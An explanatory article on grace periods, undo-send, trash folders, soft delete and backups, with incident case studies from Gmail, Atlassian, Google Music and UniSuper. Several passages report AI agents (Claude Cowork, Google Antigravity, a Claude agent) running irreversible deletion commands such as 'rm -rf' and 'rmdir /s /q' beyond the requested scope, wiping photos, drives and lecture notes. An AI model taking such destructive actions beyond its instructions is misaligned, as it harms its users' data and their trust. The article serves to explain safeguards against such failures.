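# Grace periods and deferred execution: delays that make an action cancellable

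## How a delay makes an action cancellable

A grace period is a set time between a command and its final effect, or between removing something and destroying it, during which someone can still cancel the command. Email services, file stores, cloud providers, domain registries, banks and blockchain voting systems all use grace periods, lasting from a few seconds to several weeks. They exist because people and programs regularly issue commands by mistake, and people soon regret some of the commands they meant to issue. A delay leaves time to notice and cancel these commands, but doesn't make them less common.

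### One deletion in two systems

The usual Linux command for deleting a file is `rm`, short for "remove". Its manual page, *rm(1)* by Rubin, MacKenzie, Stallman and colleagues (2026), describes a program that removes each file the user names and has no trash folder. With the option `-f`, it never asks for confirmation. The page notes that someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents, but users can't rely on this.

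According to Google, the same request in Google Drive, an online file store, moves the file to a trash folder for 30 days, during which the user can restore it. Google then deletes it permanently. A user who realises an hour later that they picked the wrong file can restore it in Google Drive but has probably lost it in the first system.

In February 2026, an AI agent caused an accident that involved both kinds of system. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a mail account, often faster than anyone reads the calls. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to his account, summarised on the AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* page, the agent instead deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family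 photos. Futurism quotes the agent admitting that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be an empty folder. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

The command bypassed the Mac's Trash, and standard recovery tools failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The photos were recovered through iCloud, Apple's online storage. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* attributes the recovery to iCloud's 30-day retention period, which had not yet run out. So the deletion was final on the computer but still reversible in iCloud.

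Watching the agent work would hardly have been a substitute for that month. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or well over 400 a second.

### From request to final effect

Every grace period follows roughly the same sequence:

```
requested → pending → final       time runs out, or someone cuts the delay short
                    → cancelled   someone cancels before then
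```

A pending action is one that a system has accepted but not yet made final. A deletion with `rm` has effectively no pending state. A deletion in Google Drive stays pending for 30 days unless the user empties the trash, which makes it final immediately.

The step into the final state is the commit point, after which the system that issued an action can no longer reverse it by itself. A forensic specialist may still piece a deleted file together after that point, and a stranger who received a misdirected payment may return it, but these recoveries depend on luck or on someone else's goodwill.

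The idea comes from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described a transaction as a group of actions that either commits, so that all its effects last, or aborts, so that none do. The database keeps a log of old values, which it can write back to undo changes to ordinary records. Gray set apart what he called real actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out money, which no log can reverse. Under his rule, the system adds the payout to a list and carries it out only after the transaction commits. Each entry has a number, so that after a crash the system can work through the list again without paying twice.

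Gray's transactions lasted a second or two, and he counted those lasting days or weeks among the problems that existing techniques could not handle. A program can find that an account is empty within a second, but a person needs longer to realise that a payment is going to the wrong supplier. A grace period gives the person that time by extending the interval in which the payment can be cancelled.

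The commit point can also come earlier than the user assumes. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents write to an SQLite database. The tool committed each update before reporting back, so when the researchers then issued the database's ordinary undo command, there was no open transaction to undo.

### Three ways to build the delay

One design delays the action before it has any effect. Gmail, for example, holds a sent message for a few seconds before passing it on. To cancel, the system only has to discard the message, and no recipient ever learns of it. The weakness is that only the sender, or a program that inspects the held message, can catch a mistake, because the action has had no effect that others could notice.

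Trash folders apply the action at once but keep the means to reverse it. Here cancelling requires a second operation, a restoration, and that can fail or fall short. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

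A trashed private file normally meets all of these conditions, but Davidov's photos did not, because he needed Apple's support staff to recover them. An email that has reached its recipient fails the last condition even if the sender kept a copy, so a mail service has to hold the message before sending it, while a file store can act immediately and reverse the action later.

Providers handle encryption keys differently, disabling them at once and destroying them later. Losing a key makes all the data encrypted under it unreadable. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, therefore disables a key as soon as a customer schedules its deletion, but waits 7 to 30 days to destroy it. Programs that still depend on the key start to fail during the wait, so the customer can see what the deletion would break while there is still time to cancel it.

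Disabling an item before deleting it differs from moving it to a trash folder, although in both cases the user has "deleted" something that still exists. When the owner of a Google Drive file puts it in the trash, other people can still open it until the final deletion. This avoids disrupting colleagues' work at first, but a colleague who needs the file may see nothing wrong for 30 days and then find it gone. Disabling the item lets people notice and object while the deletion can still be cancelled, but it causes an outage if the deletion was a mistake.

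A deletion protection flag is related to these designs but involves no delay. It is a setting on a resource, such as a cloud database, that makes delete commands fail until someone turns it off, so no deletion is ever pending. Requiring this second deliberate step protects well against a mistyped name, because the failed command draws attention to the target. It protects much less against a mistaken belief, because someone convinced that a database is obsolete will turn the flag off and delete it. A script that contains both steps will do the same. The flag gives no further protection once the delete command is accepted, which is when a grace period would begin.

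A confirmation prompt is weaker still, because it appears just after someone has typed the command, when they are most likely to believe it is right. For example, `rm -I` prompts once before removing more than three files.

### When nobody decides

Often nobody looks at a pending action. The default on expiry is what the system does in that case. It distinguishes a grace period, in which the action goes ahead unless someone objects, from an approval request, which lapses unless someone agrees.

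GitHub, a service where programmers store and release software, offers both a wait timer and required approval for deployments, the step that puts a new version of a program into use. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* says the timer can delay a job for between one minute and 30 days. If nobody intervenes, the job runs when the timer ends. A project can also name up to six people or teams as required reviewers, one of whom must approve the job. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the job fails automatically if no reviewer approves it within 30 days.

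Which default is better depends on the consequences of inattention. A grace period lets an unnoticed mistake take effect, while an approval rule makes sound work wait for a busy reviewer, who may never get to it. Approval also requires someone's attention for every action, and a reviewer with hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them. A grace period requires attention only when something looks wrong, so it takes little effort where mistakes are few and easy to see. The approval rule is safer where a mistake would be disastrous and would leave no visible sign until it is final.

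A system can also have no expiry. Google Drive used to keep trashed files until the user permanently deleted them, but in October 2020 it began deleting them automatically after 30 days, according to the University of Michigan's notice to staff and students, *Google Drive will automatically delete trash after 30 days*. Under the old rule, users never lost a file because they forgot to restore it, but a file they wanted gone could stay in the trash for years. The notice presented the change as a way to make sure that deleted items are actually removed.

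### Backups and compensation

A backup differs from a grace period, though people often treat them alike because both can bring back a lost file. A backup is a separate copy of an earlier state. It does not delay any action, and restoring it can reverse more than the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change the file afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. In all eight trials with a later change, the restoration erased the second writer's work. A more careful procedure, which merged the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both changed the same line, it left the file alone. These were small artificial files, so the trials don't show how often the problem arises in practice, though the mechanism is clear. Cancelling a held action doesn't carry this risk, because no later work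 builds on it.

Backups have the advantage of also covering actions that never passed through a delay. In November 2026 a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were recovered through Dropbox. File-syncing services like Dropbox partly resemble both backups and grace periods, because they hold a copy elsewhere but keep deleted files only for a limited time.

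An outside effect is a change in a system, or in a person's knowledge, that the party taking the action does not control. Neither a backup nor a late cancellation can reverse it. The party can only compensate for it, with a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. In Gray's simplest example, an employer who has underpaid a worker makes a further payment. In his harder example, a travel agent has booked flights, a car and a hotel, and the customer then cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, so the agent cannot abort it alone and has to ask that company to cancel it. Gray proposed that the system record, when the agent makes each booking, which later step would offset it. If no such step worked, the system could at least send a human a request for help.

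Compensating for an action usually involves some loss. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give the examples of a correction sent after a wrong email and a ticket cancelled for a fee. They argue that once an AI agent has taken an action that can only be compensated for, and it turns out to conflict with the user's wishes, better planning cannot avoid the loss. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so it is not much of a discovery, but the practical advice they draw from it is sound. They recommend changing the tools, for instance by adding ways to cancel, or postponing the irreversible steps.

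### What to ask of any delay

The same few questions apply to an email, an encryption key or a bank transfer:

- What does the system hold, and for how long?
- Who would notice a mistake, and how soon?
- Who can cancel?
- Who can shorten or skip the delay?
- What does the delay cost?

Detection time is the time between a mistaken action and the moment a person or program notices it. If it is longer than the grace period, the delay only postpones the loss. A 30-day trash folder gives little protection to a file that its owner opens once a year at tax time.

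Some participants in an action can lose the right to cancel before others. When several databases take part in one transaction, a coordinator asks each whether it is ready to commit, a procedure Gray compares to a wedding. Any database may refuse, but once it agrees, it can no longer withdraw on its own, even though the transaction isn't final until the coordinator announces the result.

Many systems have a bypass path, a way to take the same action without the delay. The terminal was one in Davidov's case. Others are deliberate, as on GitHub, where administrators can by default override both the wait timer and the required reviewers, unless the project forbids it. Bypass paths are useful because urgent repairs cannot always wait, but they limit the delay's protection to those who cannot bypass it or choose not to.

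A delay has drawbacks for correct actions as well as mistaken ones. Files in Google Drive's trash keep using the owner's storage until they are permanently deleted. A held email arrives late even when it contains no mistakes, and few people would accept a 30-day delay on their email.

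## Undo-send in email

The grace period for an email has to fall before delivery, and in Gmail, Google's email service, it lasts 30 seconds at most.

### What happens after "Send" in Gmail

When a user clicks "Send", Gmail displays "Message sent" with an "Undo" link, but it is still holding the message. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, users can set the hold to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds in their settings. A user who clicks "Undo" in time gets the message back as a draft. Otherwise, Gmail sends the message when the time runs out and cannot retrieve it. Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* suggests "delay send" as a more accurate name.

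The Google designer Michael Leggett announced Gmail's undo-send feature as an experiment on 19 March 2009. In *New in Labs*, Leggett (2009) said an email to "the wrong Larry" had prompted it, and described earlier attempts to stop messages by closing the browser or unplugging the internet, though Gmail nearly always sent them first. The feature then held messages for five seconds. Leggett theorized that this would catch most regrettable emails, but gave no figures to support this.

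Leggett also promised that Google would still send the message if the user closed Gmail or the browser crashed during the hold. Sending by default when the hold expires suits email, since most messages are correct and people expect them to arrive after they shut their laptops, but it also means that shutting the laptop in a panic doesn't cancel the message.

A month later, the hold could last up to 10 seconds (Krishnan, 2009, *Google's e-mail add-ons are fun*). Google made the feature a regular setting in June 2015 but left it off for people who had not used the experimental version (Google, 2015, *Undo Send for Gmail on the web*). By 2023, the default hold was five seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*).

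Users can have less time to cancel an email than the hold lasts. In 2015, according to CIO's *Google finally makes Undo Send an official Gmail feature*, Gmail's "Undo" link disappeared as soon as the user moved to another page, so someone who had chosen a 30-second hold but clicked on the next email after three seconds had only those three seconds to cancel.

### Recall after delivery

Some mail systems can also recall a message, deleting it from the recipient's mailbox after delivery. Recall depends on the recipient's system, because the message is now stored there. AOL's early "Unsend" feature worked only between AOL members, as Silicon UK noted when Gmail's feature appeared.

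Microsoft offers message recall in Exchange Online, its hosted mail service for organisations. The older version relied on the recipient having Outlook for Windows open, and it could remove only unread messages in the inbox. In 2023 Microsoft moved recall to its own servers. The sender's request now goes out as a special message. A program on the server intercepts it and deletes the original from each mailbox. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the program keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

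Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports an average success rate above 90% for the new version of recall. It gives the old version's rate as about 50% in the text and 40% in a table, but only the 40% figure fits the claim that the new version is more than twice as effective. The comparison is based on use by Microsoft's own employees, so an organisation that keeps some mailboxes on its own servers, where the new recall doesn't work, should expect a lower rate.

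Success here means that the server deleted the message, even if the recipient had already read it. The new version can remove messages that people have already opened, which probably explains part of the improvement. Removing an opened message helps a sender who wants to keep an outdated attachment out of circulation, but does little for someone who has sent a colleague's salary to the whole department. Copies that a recipient forwarded manually also survive, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, and a recalled message still turns up in legal searches if the mailbox is under a litigation hold.

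Microsoft's Message Recall allows much more time than Gmail's hold. The 2023 version had no time limit. Microsoft later set a default maximum age of 365 days for messages that can be recalled, which administrators can change to anything from five minutes to ten years, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*.

Until 2026, senders could recall messages only from mailboxes within their own organisation. Microsoft could technically have extended recall to other Exchange Online customers but cited legal and privacy reasons for not doing so, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023). If recall worked across organisations, a supplier could delete a price quotation from a customer's mailbox after the customer had relied on it.

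In August 2026 Microsoft began to allow message recall between organisations. *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that an administrator at the receiving organisation has to turn the feature on and list the outside organisations whose recalls it will accept. All other outside recalls fail. This suits companies that work together closely, but when an email goes to a stranger by mistake, the stranger's organisation probably hasn't listed the sender's.

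### Open standards for holding mail

Gmail's hold is a feature of one company's product, but two open standards let any mail app ask a server for something similar.

SMTP is the protocol that mail apps use to hand messages to a server and that servers use to pass them on. *SMTP Submission Service Extension for Future Message Release* (White and Vaudreuil, 2007), published as RFC 4865, defines an option called FUTURERELEASE that lets an app ask the server to hold a message before releasing it. The app specifies either a number of seconds with `HOLDFOR` or a date and time with `HOLDUNTIL`. There are two forms because some devices have no accurate clock and others don't know their time zone. The server announces the longest hold it allows and must reject requests for longer ones. It must not release an accepted message early.

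White and Vaudreuil designed the FUTURERELEASE extension for scheduled announcements and birthday greetings rather than for correcting mistakes. It lets an app ask the server to hold a message but adds no new SMTP commands, so it does not by itself give the sender a way to cancel the message during the delay.

The newer standard, JMAP, supplies the missing command. It is a protocol for exchanging data between mail apps and servers, and RFC 8621 covers its use for email. Each attempt to send a message creates a record called an EmailSubmission, whose `undoStatus` field has one of three values:

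- `pending`: it may still be possible to cancel.
- `final`: the server has passed the message to at least one recipient and cannot recall it.
- `canceled`: no recipient will get the message.

Suppose Ana writes to Ben at another company, and her server supports both standards. She clicks "Send" at 09:00:00 with a 30-second hold:

```
09:00:00  Ana's app submits the message with HOLDFOR=30.
          The server sets undoStatus to "pending" and sendAt to 09:00:30.

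If Ana clicks "Undo" at 09:00:12, the app asks the server to change `undoStatus` to "canceled". The server accepts the change, and Ben never gets the message.

If Ana does nothing:
09:00:30  The server releases the message.
          Once Ben's server has it, undoStatus can change to "final".
```

JMAP lets a server leave the status at `pending` even after it has sent the message. If Ana then tries to cancel, the server returns the error `cannotUnsend`. An app should therefore wait for the server to accept the change before telling her the message is cancelled. If she had written to ten people and the message had already reached one of them, she could no longer use the status field to cancel it for the other nine.

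If a user deletes the email during the hold, or the app deletes its EmailSubmission record, the server still sends the message. Deleting the EmailSubmission record also removes what the app needed to cancel the message. A programmer or an AI agent trying to clean up after itself could easily make this mistake.

Support for the standards also varies between servers. The bug report *SMTP FUTURERELEASE* describes a version of the Stalwart mail server that expects `HOLDUNTIL` as a count of seconds since 1970, although the standard requires a written date and time. Developers who rely on a hold should test it on the server they will use.

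### Email sent by programs

AI agents often send email through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. Google's reference for the Gmail API describes `messages.send` as sending the message to the recipients in its "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" fields. The command has no setting for delaying or cancelling the send. The API therefore bypasses the "Undo" link that a user may rely on, and a developer should assume that the commit point is the moment the agent calls the command.

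Microsoft's undo feature is also part of the mail app. Outlook.com users choose the length of the delay in the settings for writing messages, and the undo prompt appears below their message list, according to Microsoft's *Recall or replace an email message that you sent in Outlook*. Developers who send mail through Graph, Microsoft's API, shouldn't count on that setting to delay their messages. An agent that operates Gmail's website would get the delay, but it would have to notice its mistake and click "Undo" within seconds.

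Developers who want a grace period for mail sent through the Gmail API can build one from drafts. The API has a separate command for sending an existing draft, which Ballerina, a programming language with a Gmail connector, lists as `drafts/send`. A simple version would work like this:

1. The agent's "send" tool saves a draft and adds an entry to an outbox, a store of waiting messages, with a release time and the status "pending".
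2. The tool reports to the agent that the message is pending, so that the agent doesn't tell its user that the email has gone.
3. The user gets a notification with a cancel button, while a program checks the message for obvious faults.
4. At the release time, a separate program sends the draft if its status is still "pending".

The outbox needs a rule for a cancellation that arrives just as the release begins. The release program should first change the status from "pending" to "releasing", and the cancel button should change it from "pending" to "cancelled". If the database lets only one of these changes succeed, the user never sees "cancelled" for a message that is on its way. A crash just after sending is harder to handle, because the restarted program may have no record of whether the message was sent. It should check the sent folder before retrying, or the recipient may get two copies.

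The agent must also be unable to bypass the outbox. If it has the mail account's password or access token, it can call `messages.send` directly, so only the release program should have those credentials. The `drafts/send` command also accepts an updated draft when sending, so the message sent can differ from the one the user saw. The outbox should keep a copy of the approved text and refuse to send anything else.

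Holding an outgoing email for five seconds would be far too short for review unless a program did all the checking. A program can detect within a second that an email mentions an attachment but has none, or that an address is missing from the customer list. A person has to see the notification first, which may take minutes or hours, so the right length for the hold depends on that delay. Some agent software holds emails and other external actions until the whole task has been checked.

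### A countdown before Facebook posts

People also regret some of what they publish on Facebook. *A field trial of privacy nudges for facebook* (Wang, Leon and colleagues, 2014) tested two changes to the site with 28 users over six weeks. One reminded users who would see a post, and the other briefly delayed publication. The reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without much burden. Participants found the delay both helpful and annoying.

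*Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, by Wang, Leon and colleagues, describes in more detail how people used the countdown in an earlier pilot. While users typed, a notice warned them that they would have 10 seconds to cancel. After they clicked "Post", a countdown began, with buttons to cancel, edit or post at once. In the summer of 2012, the researchers divided 21 participants among three designs: the countdown, pictures of people who could see the post, and a countdown with a warning about the post's tone. Participants used Facebook normally for 11 days on average and then with their assigned design for 12.

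The browser add-on recorded 1,209 posts and comments across all three groups, including days when the site was unchanged. One man with the plain countdown said he had cancelled several posts because he realised they were unnecessary, and his activity fell by more than seven posts a day. Another man in the same group thought he was posting less, but the logs showed no change. Two women used the time mainly to review and improve their wording.

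The researchers ran no statistical tests and did not claim that the countdown caused the changes. The pilot provides examples of cancelled and edited posts, but no reliable estimate of how often a countdown prevents regret. The countdown was also more prominent than Gmail's link, with a warning before the user posted and an edit button afterwards, so it probably made users reconsider more often than a silent delay would.

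Some of the complaints were about technical faults that stopped posts from appearing, and one participant said the application was "eating my posts". Others were about the wait itself. One man disliked having to wait or click again when he knew exactly what he wanted to say. Some participants wanted the "Post now" button to be easier to see, but the researchers worried that people would then click it out of habit, defeating the purpose of the countdown. Gmail avoids this problem by letting people do other work during the hold, though they are then less likely to look at the message again.

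Prompts that ask people to reconsider have had mixed results. *ENAGRAM* (2022) tested pop-up warnings with 24 people who posted through an app modelled on Instagram. Participants published 85 posts from the pop-up, and in only two cases clicked "edit" and then changed the picture or caption. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) tested a prompt that asked people who were about to post an offensive tweet whether they wanted to review it, and found a decrease in offensive content. That prompt appeared only when there was a particular reason to reconsider, whereas a countdown delays every post and gives no reason.

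### Slips and errors of judgment

A slip is an action that differs from what the person meant to do. Leggett, for example, meant to write to one Larry and wrote to another. Misspelled names and messages sent half-finished are also slips. The sender already knows what the message should have been, so a glance is often enough to notice a wrong address or a missing attachment. The sender can catch these mistakes in a few seconds if they look at the message again.

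In an error of judgment, the sender does what they meant to do, but it was a bad idea. An angry reply seems right to its author for as long as the anger lasts, which is usually longer than 30 seconds. Leggett's announcement similarly distinguished mistakes noticed immediately from messages regretted "the morning after". Krishnan describes a separate Google experiment for some of the latter, Mail Goggles, which made people solve a few maths problems before sending email late at night.

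False content is even harder to catch. A sender who believes an invoice total is correct will still believe it half a minute later. Checking the recipient again also won't help a sender who has fallen for an impostor's address, because that is the address they meant to use.

Several readers of Ask Leo! wanted longer holds, from a few minutes to an hour. One had set Outlook to delay every message leaving the organisation by a minute and send internal mail at once, which is sensible because recall may still work internally. A longer hold gives an angry sender more time to calm down, but it helps much less with false statements, which the recipient is often the most likely to spot. Someone other than the sender has to read the message during the hold to catch that kind of mistake.

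## Trash folders and soft delete

A deletion can wait much longer than an outgoing email, so many file stores, mail systems and databases delete in two steps. The first step hides the item, and the second, the purge, destroys it.

### From "expunge" to the desktop trash

On TOPS-20, a 1970s operating system that let many people share one computer, the `DELETE` command only marked a file as deleted. `UNDELETE` brought it back, and `EXPUNGE` destroyed it and freed the disk space. Logging out also expunged deleted files, so users had until the end of the session to change their minds.

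IMAP, the protocol many mail apps use to read a mailbox on a server, works the same way. An app marks a message for deletion with the flag `\Deleted`, and the message stays in the mailbox until the app sends `EXPUNGE`. `CLOSE` also permanently removes every flagged message when it closes the mailbox, while `UNSELECT` closes the mailbox without removing them. A programmer who confuses the two can purge messages that the user still hoped to restore.

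Apple's Lisa computer had an on-screen wastebasket in 1983, and the Macintosh followed with its Trash a year later. Early Macs emptied the Trash at shutdown, much as TOPS-20 erased deleted files at logout. From 1991 the Trash kept files until the user emptied it, and Microsoft added the Recycle Bin in Windows 95.

### Soft delete in a database

A database can delete in two steps with one extra column. Suppose an online shop adds a column called `deleted_at` to its table of customers and leaves it empty for every current customer. Four commands then do all the work:

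```sql
-- Soft delete: mark customer 42 as deleted
UPDATE customer SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 42;

-- Ordinary query: show only current customers
SELECT * FROM customer WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;

-- Restore: remove the mark
UPDATE customer SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 42;

-- Purge job, which runs every night
DELETE FROM customer WHERE deleted_at < now() - interval '30 days';
```

A soft-deleted row stays in its table until the purge job removes it, but the database doesn't enforce this delay. If an administrator, or an AI agent with the database password, runs a plain `DELETE`, the row disappears immediately.

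Soft delete doesn't automatically extend to related records. A database normally has a rule, called a foreign key, that ties each order to an existing customer. If customer 42 has orders, an ordinary deletion of that customer is either blocked by the rule or removes the orders too. A soft delete does neither, because the customer's row still exists, so a developer has to write code that marks the orders as well. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, includes these dependent deletions among the things to sort out when a live application switches to soft delete. Code that restores the customer must also bring back the orders that were deleted with the customer, but not one that the customer had deleted a week earlier.

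### Google's layers

Large services combine several delays, because a user's trash folder does nothing about a programmer's mistake. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes the following layers:

| Layer | What happens to the data | Who can restore them | Mistakes it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User trash | The item moves to a folder that the user can open | The user | The user's own |
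| Soft deletion | The app hides the item, commonly for 15, 30, 45 or 60 days | Support staff and administrators | Developers' mistakes, and those of users who emptied the trash |
| Lazy deletion | The app loses access, but the storage system keeps the data for up to a few weeks | The storage provider | Mistakes by the provider's own developers, then by its customers' |
| Backups | Separate copies exist, some of them on tape | Engineers, more slowly | Losses that got past the other layers |

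In Google's most popular productivity apps, emptying the trash soft-deletes the items in it. The user can no longer see them, but support staff can restore them. This also helps people whose accounts have been hijacked, because hijackers commonly delete the owner's data before using the account for spam.

Lazy deletion, in which the storage system itself delays destruction, protects against faulty code. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing system well. Such a developer can easily write a program that skips the soft delete, but the program cannot skip the storage system's delay by accident. Google built soft deletion into Blobstore, its internal store for large files, and credits it with saving teams from much worse losses on several occasions.

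Replication and revision history protect against mistaken deletion less than people might expect. Replication keeps identical copies in several places, so a mistaken deletion spreads to all of them, probably before anyone notices. Revision history lets people return to an earlier version of a document, but some implementations erase the history along with the document.

Google sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data longer than 60 days, because in its experience people or programs detect most account hijackings and data problems within that time. Railway, a hosting company, keeps soft-deleted data for 48 hours. Google's figure is useful but rough, because "most" could mean 55% or 95% and the count leaves out losses that nobody noticed. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual corruption or deletion that came to light weeks or months after a bug reached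 the live service.

Google also runs programs that look for inconsistencies, such as a file that appears in a Google Drive folder but has no contents. Gmail's checks take at most 24 hours to find bugs that make stored data inconsistent. They use a significant share of Gmail's computing capacity, but finding bugs in a day instead of weeks makes every delay more useful.

### The Google Music deletions

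A purge at Google Music went wrong in 2012. The service had a program that destroyed tracks after users deleted them, as Google's privacy policy required. Engineers rewrote it to run faster, and the new version first ran on 6 February, removing the entries that pointed to the audio files. Nothing seemed wrong, so the engineers let a second stage remove the audio itself.

On 6 March a user reported that some tracks were being skipped. Two days later, engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references belonging to 21,000 users. Its stages depended on earlier stages having finished, but those had slowed as the service grew, so the program sometimes acted on outdated information.

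A trash folder could not have helped, because the users had never deleted these tracks. A delay before the storage system permanently erased files could have helped, but the first complaint came 29 days after the first run, so a delay of only two or three weeks would have been too short to save the first files deleted.

Google trucked in more than 5,000 backup tapes and recovered 436,223 tracks from them. The other 161,000 or so had disappeared before the backup system copied them. Most were store-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace from the originals, and it prompted users' devices to upload the rest again. Google then added monitoring for runaway deletions. The chapter suggests an alarm when total deletions reach, for example, ten times their 95th percentile.

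### Atlassian's permanent-delete mode

Atlassian sells software for managing projects and sharing documents. On 5 April 2022 its engineers meant to remove an outdated app from customers' sites, but their script deleted the sites themselves.

According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), the team that requested the removal had supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's. The deletion interface accepted either kind without warning which it was about to delete. Colleagues had reviewed the script and checked which command it called and how, but did not compare the identifiers with the intended target. A test in a separate environment couldn't reveal the error because those identifiers didn't exist there. A first live run on 30 sites went well because its list predated the mix-up and contained the right identifiers.

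The engineers ran the script in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong list, according to Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath (quoted in TechRadar, 2022). The script could either mark items for deletion, which left them recoverable, or delete them permanently, which Atlassian needed for legal compliance. The later review describes the identifiers in detail but does not mention the mode, although the mode was why no grace period applied.

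The script deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. A customer opened a support ticket eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at an even pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Atlassian connected the ticket to the script an hour and seven minutes later, after the script had finished.

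Atlassian had backups, and almost no customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data, but restoring the sites took up to 14 days. The databases held many customers' data together, so engineers couldn't roll back a whole database without affecting everyone else. Their first method created a new site for each deleted one, with new identifiers, so they then had to update the identifiers throughout the data. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method, essentially an undelete function built during the outage, recreated the deleted records under their old identifiers, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours.

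The script had also deleted contact details for the sites' administrators. Many customers couldn't report the problem through the usual form because it required the address of a working site. A grace period is of little use if the initial deletion also leaves users unable to object before the data is permanently deleted.

Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions and promised soft deletes across all its systems. By August 2022 it had reduced the number of internal services that could delete sites, according to its update that month. In its November update, the company said it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, show administrators an alert, and restore the site if they asked. Users would lose access immediately, so they would probably notice a mistaken deletion within minutes, as they did in April, leaving almost two weeks to cancel it. A mistaken suspension would still cause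 an outage, but it would be much shorter than the one in April.

### A year's delay without notice

In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a large part of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a "private cloud", a group of servers reserved for UniSuper. They left one field blank, not knowing that the tool would then set the private cloud to be deleted automatically after one year.

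The deletion was thus pending for a year, far longer than anything stays in a trash folder, but nobody could cancel it because nobody knew about it. Google Cloud normally notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they have requested. UniSuper hadn't requested one, so it received no notice. This seems backwards, since a customer who hasn't asked for a deletion most needs a warning. Whether a customer gets a notice should depend on what is about to be deleted, regardless of who or what started the deletion.

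UniSuper was down from 2 to 15 May, according to TechSpot. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) notes that replication did not stop the deletion, and says the fund would have lost all its data on Google Cloud without a backup held by another company. TechSpot also lists backups among the losses. Google Cloud's more detailed account contradicts this, saying that UniSuper's backups in Google's separate storage service, in the same region, survived and helped in the recovery, as did third-party backup software. Either way, UniSuper needed copies that the automatic deletion did not reach.

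Google Cloud has since retired the internal tool, corrected the automatic deletion and checked its other private clouds for the same setting.

### AI agents and the recycle bin

On a personal computer, the trash is usually a feature of the file manager, the program that displays files and folders. When a user deletes a file there, the program moves it to a special folder. A command such as `rm` on a Mac or `rmdir` on Windows instead removes the item directly. konomi.app's *Delete Files and Folders* warns that items deleted with the Windows commands normally do not go to the Recycle Bin. AI agents do much of their work through the command line, so their deletions often bypass the trash, a safeguard that their users take for granted.

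Late in 2025, a Greek photographer identified as Tassos M was using Antigravity, Google's programming agent, to build an app for sorting photos. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he had chosen a mode that let the agent run commands without asking. It wiped his entire D: drive while trying to clear temporary project files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. `/s` deletes a folder and everything in it, and `/q`, as Microsoft explains, turns off the confirmation prompt. Without `/q`, Windows would have shown the prompt, but the files would still have bypassed the Recycle Bin. Tassos could not recover them, though he had most of them on another drive.

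In a post called *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, another user reported a similar accident. The agent said it had run `rmdir /s /q \`. On Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the top of the drive, whatever folder the program is working in, so one stray character can make a command meant to delete a small folder delete a whole drive. The agent's explanation is the only evidence of the cause, and agents' accounts of their own mistakes are not always reliable.

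Synchronisation can spread a deletion to other copies of a file. According to dev.ua, after Claude Cowork deleted the Davidov family's photos, iCloud looked empty too because it had already copied the deletion. The photos were still recoverable because iCloud's retention period also covers files that users delete on other devices, according to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the recovery of the notes to Dropbox's version history, which the agent could not reach. It also explains how an agent deleted 48,000 files in September, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows entry that looks like a folder but leads to one elsewhere. Restricting an agent to a copy is a sensible precaution, but it works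 only if the copy is really separate.

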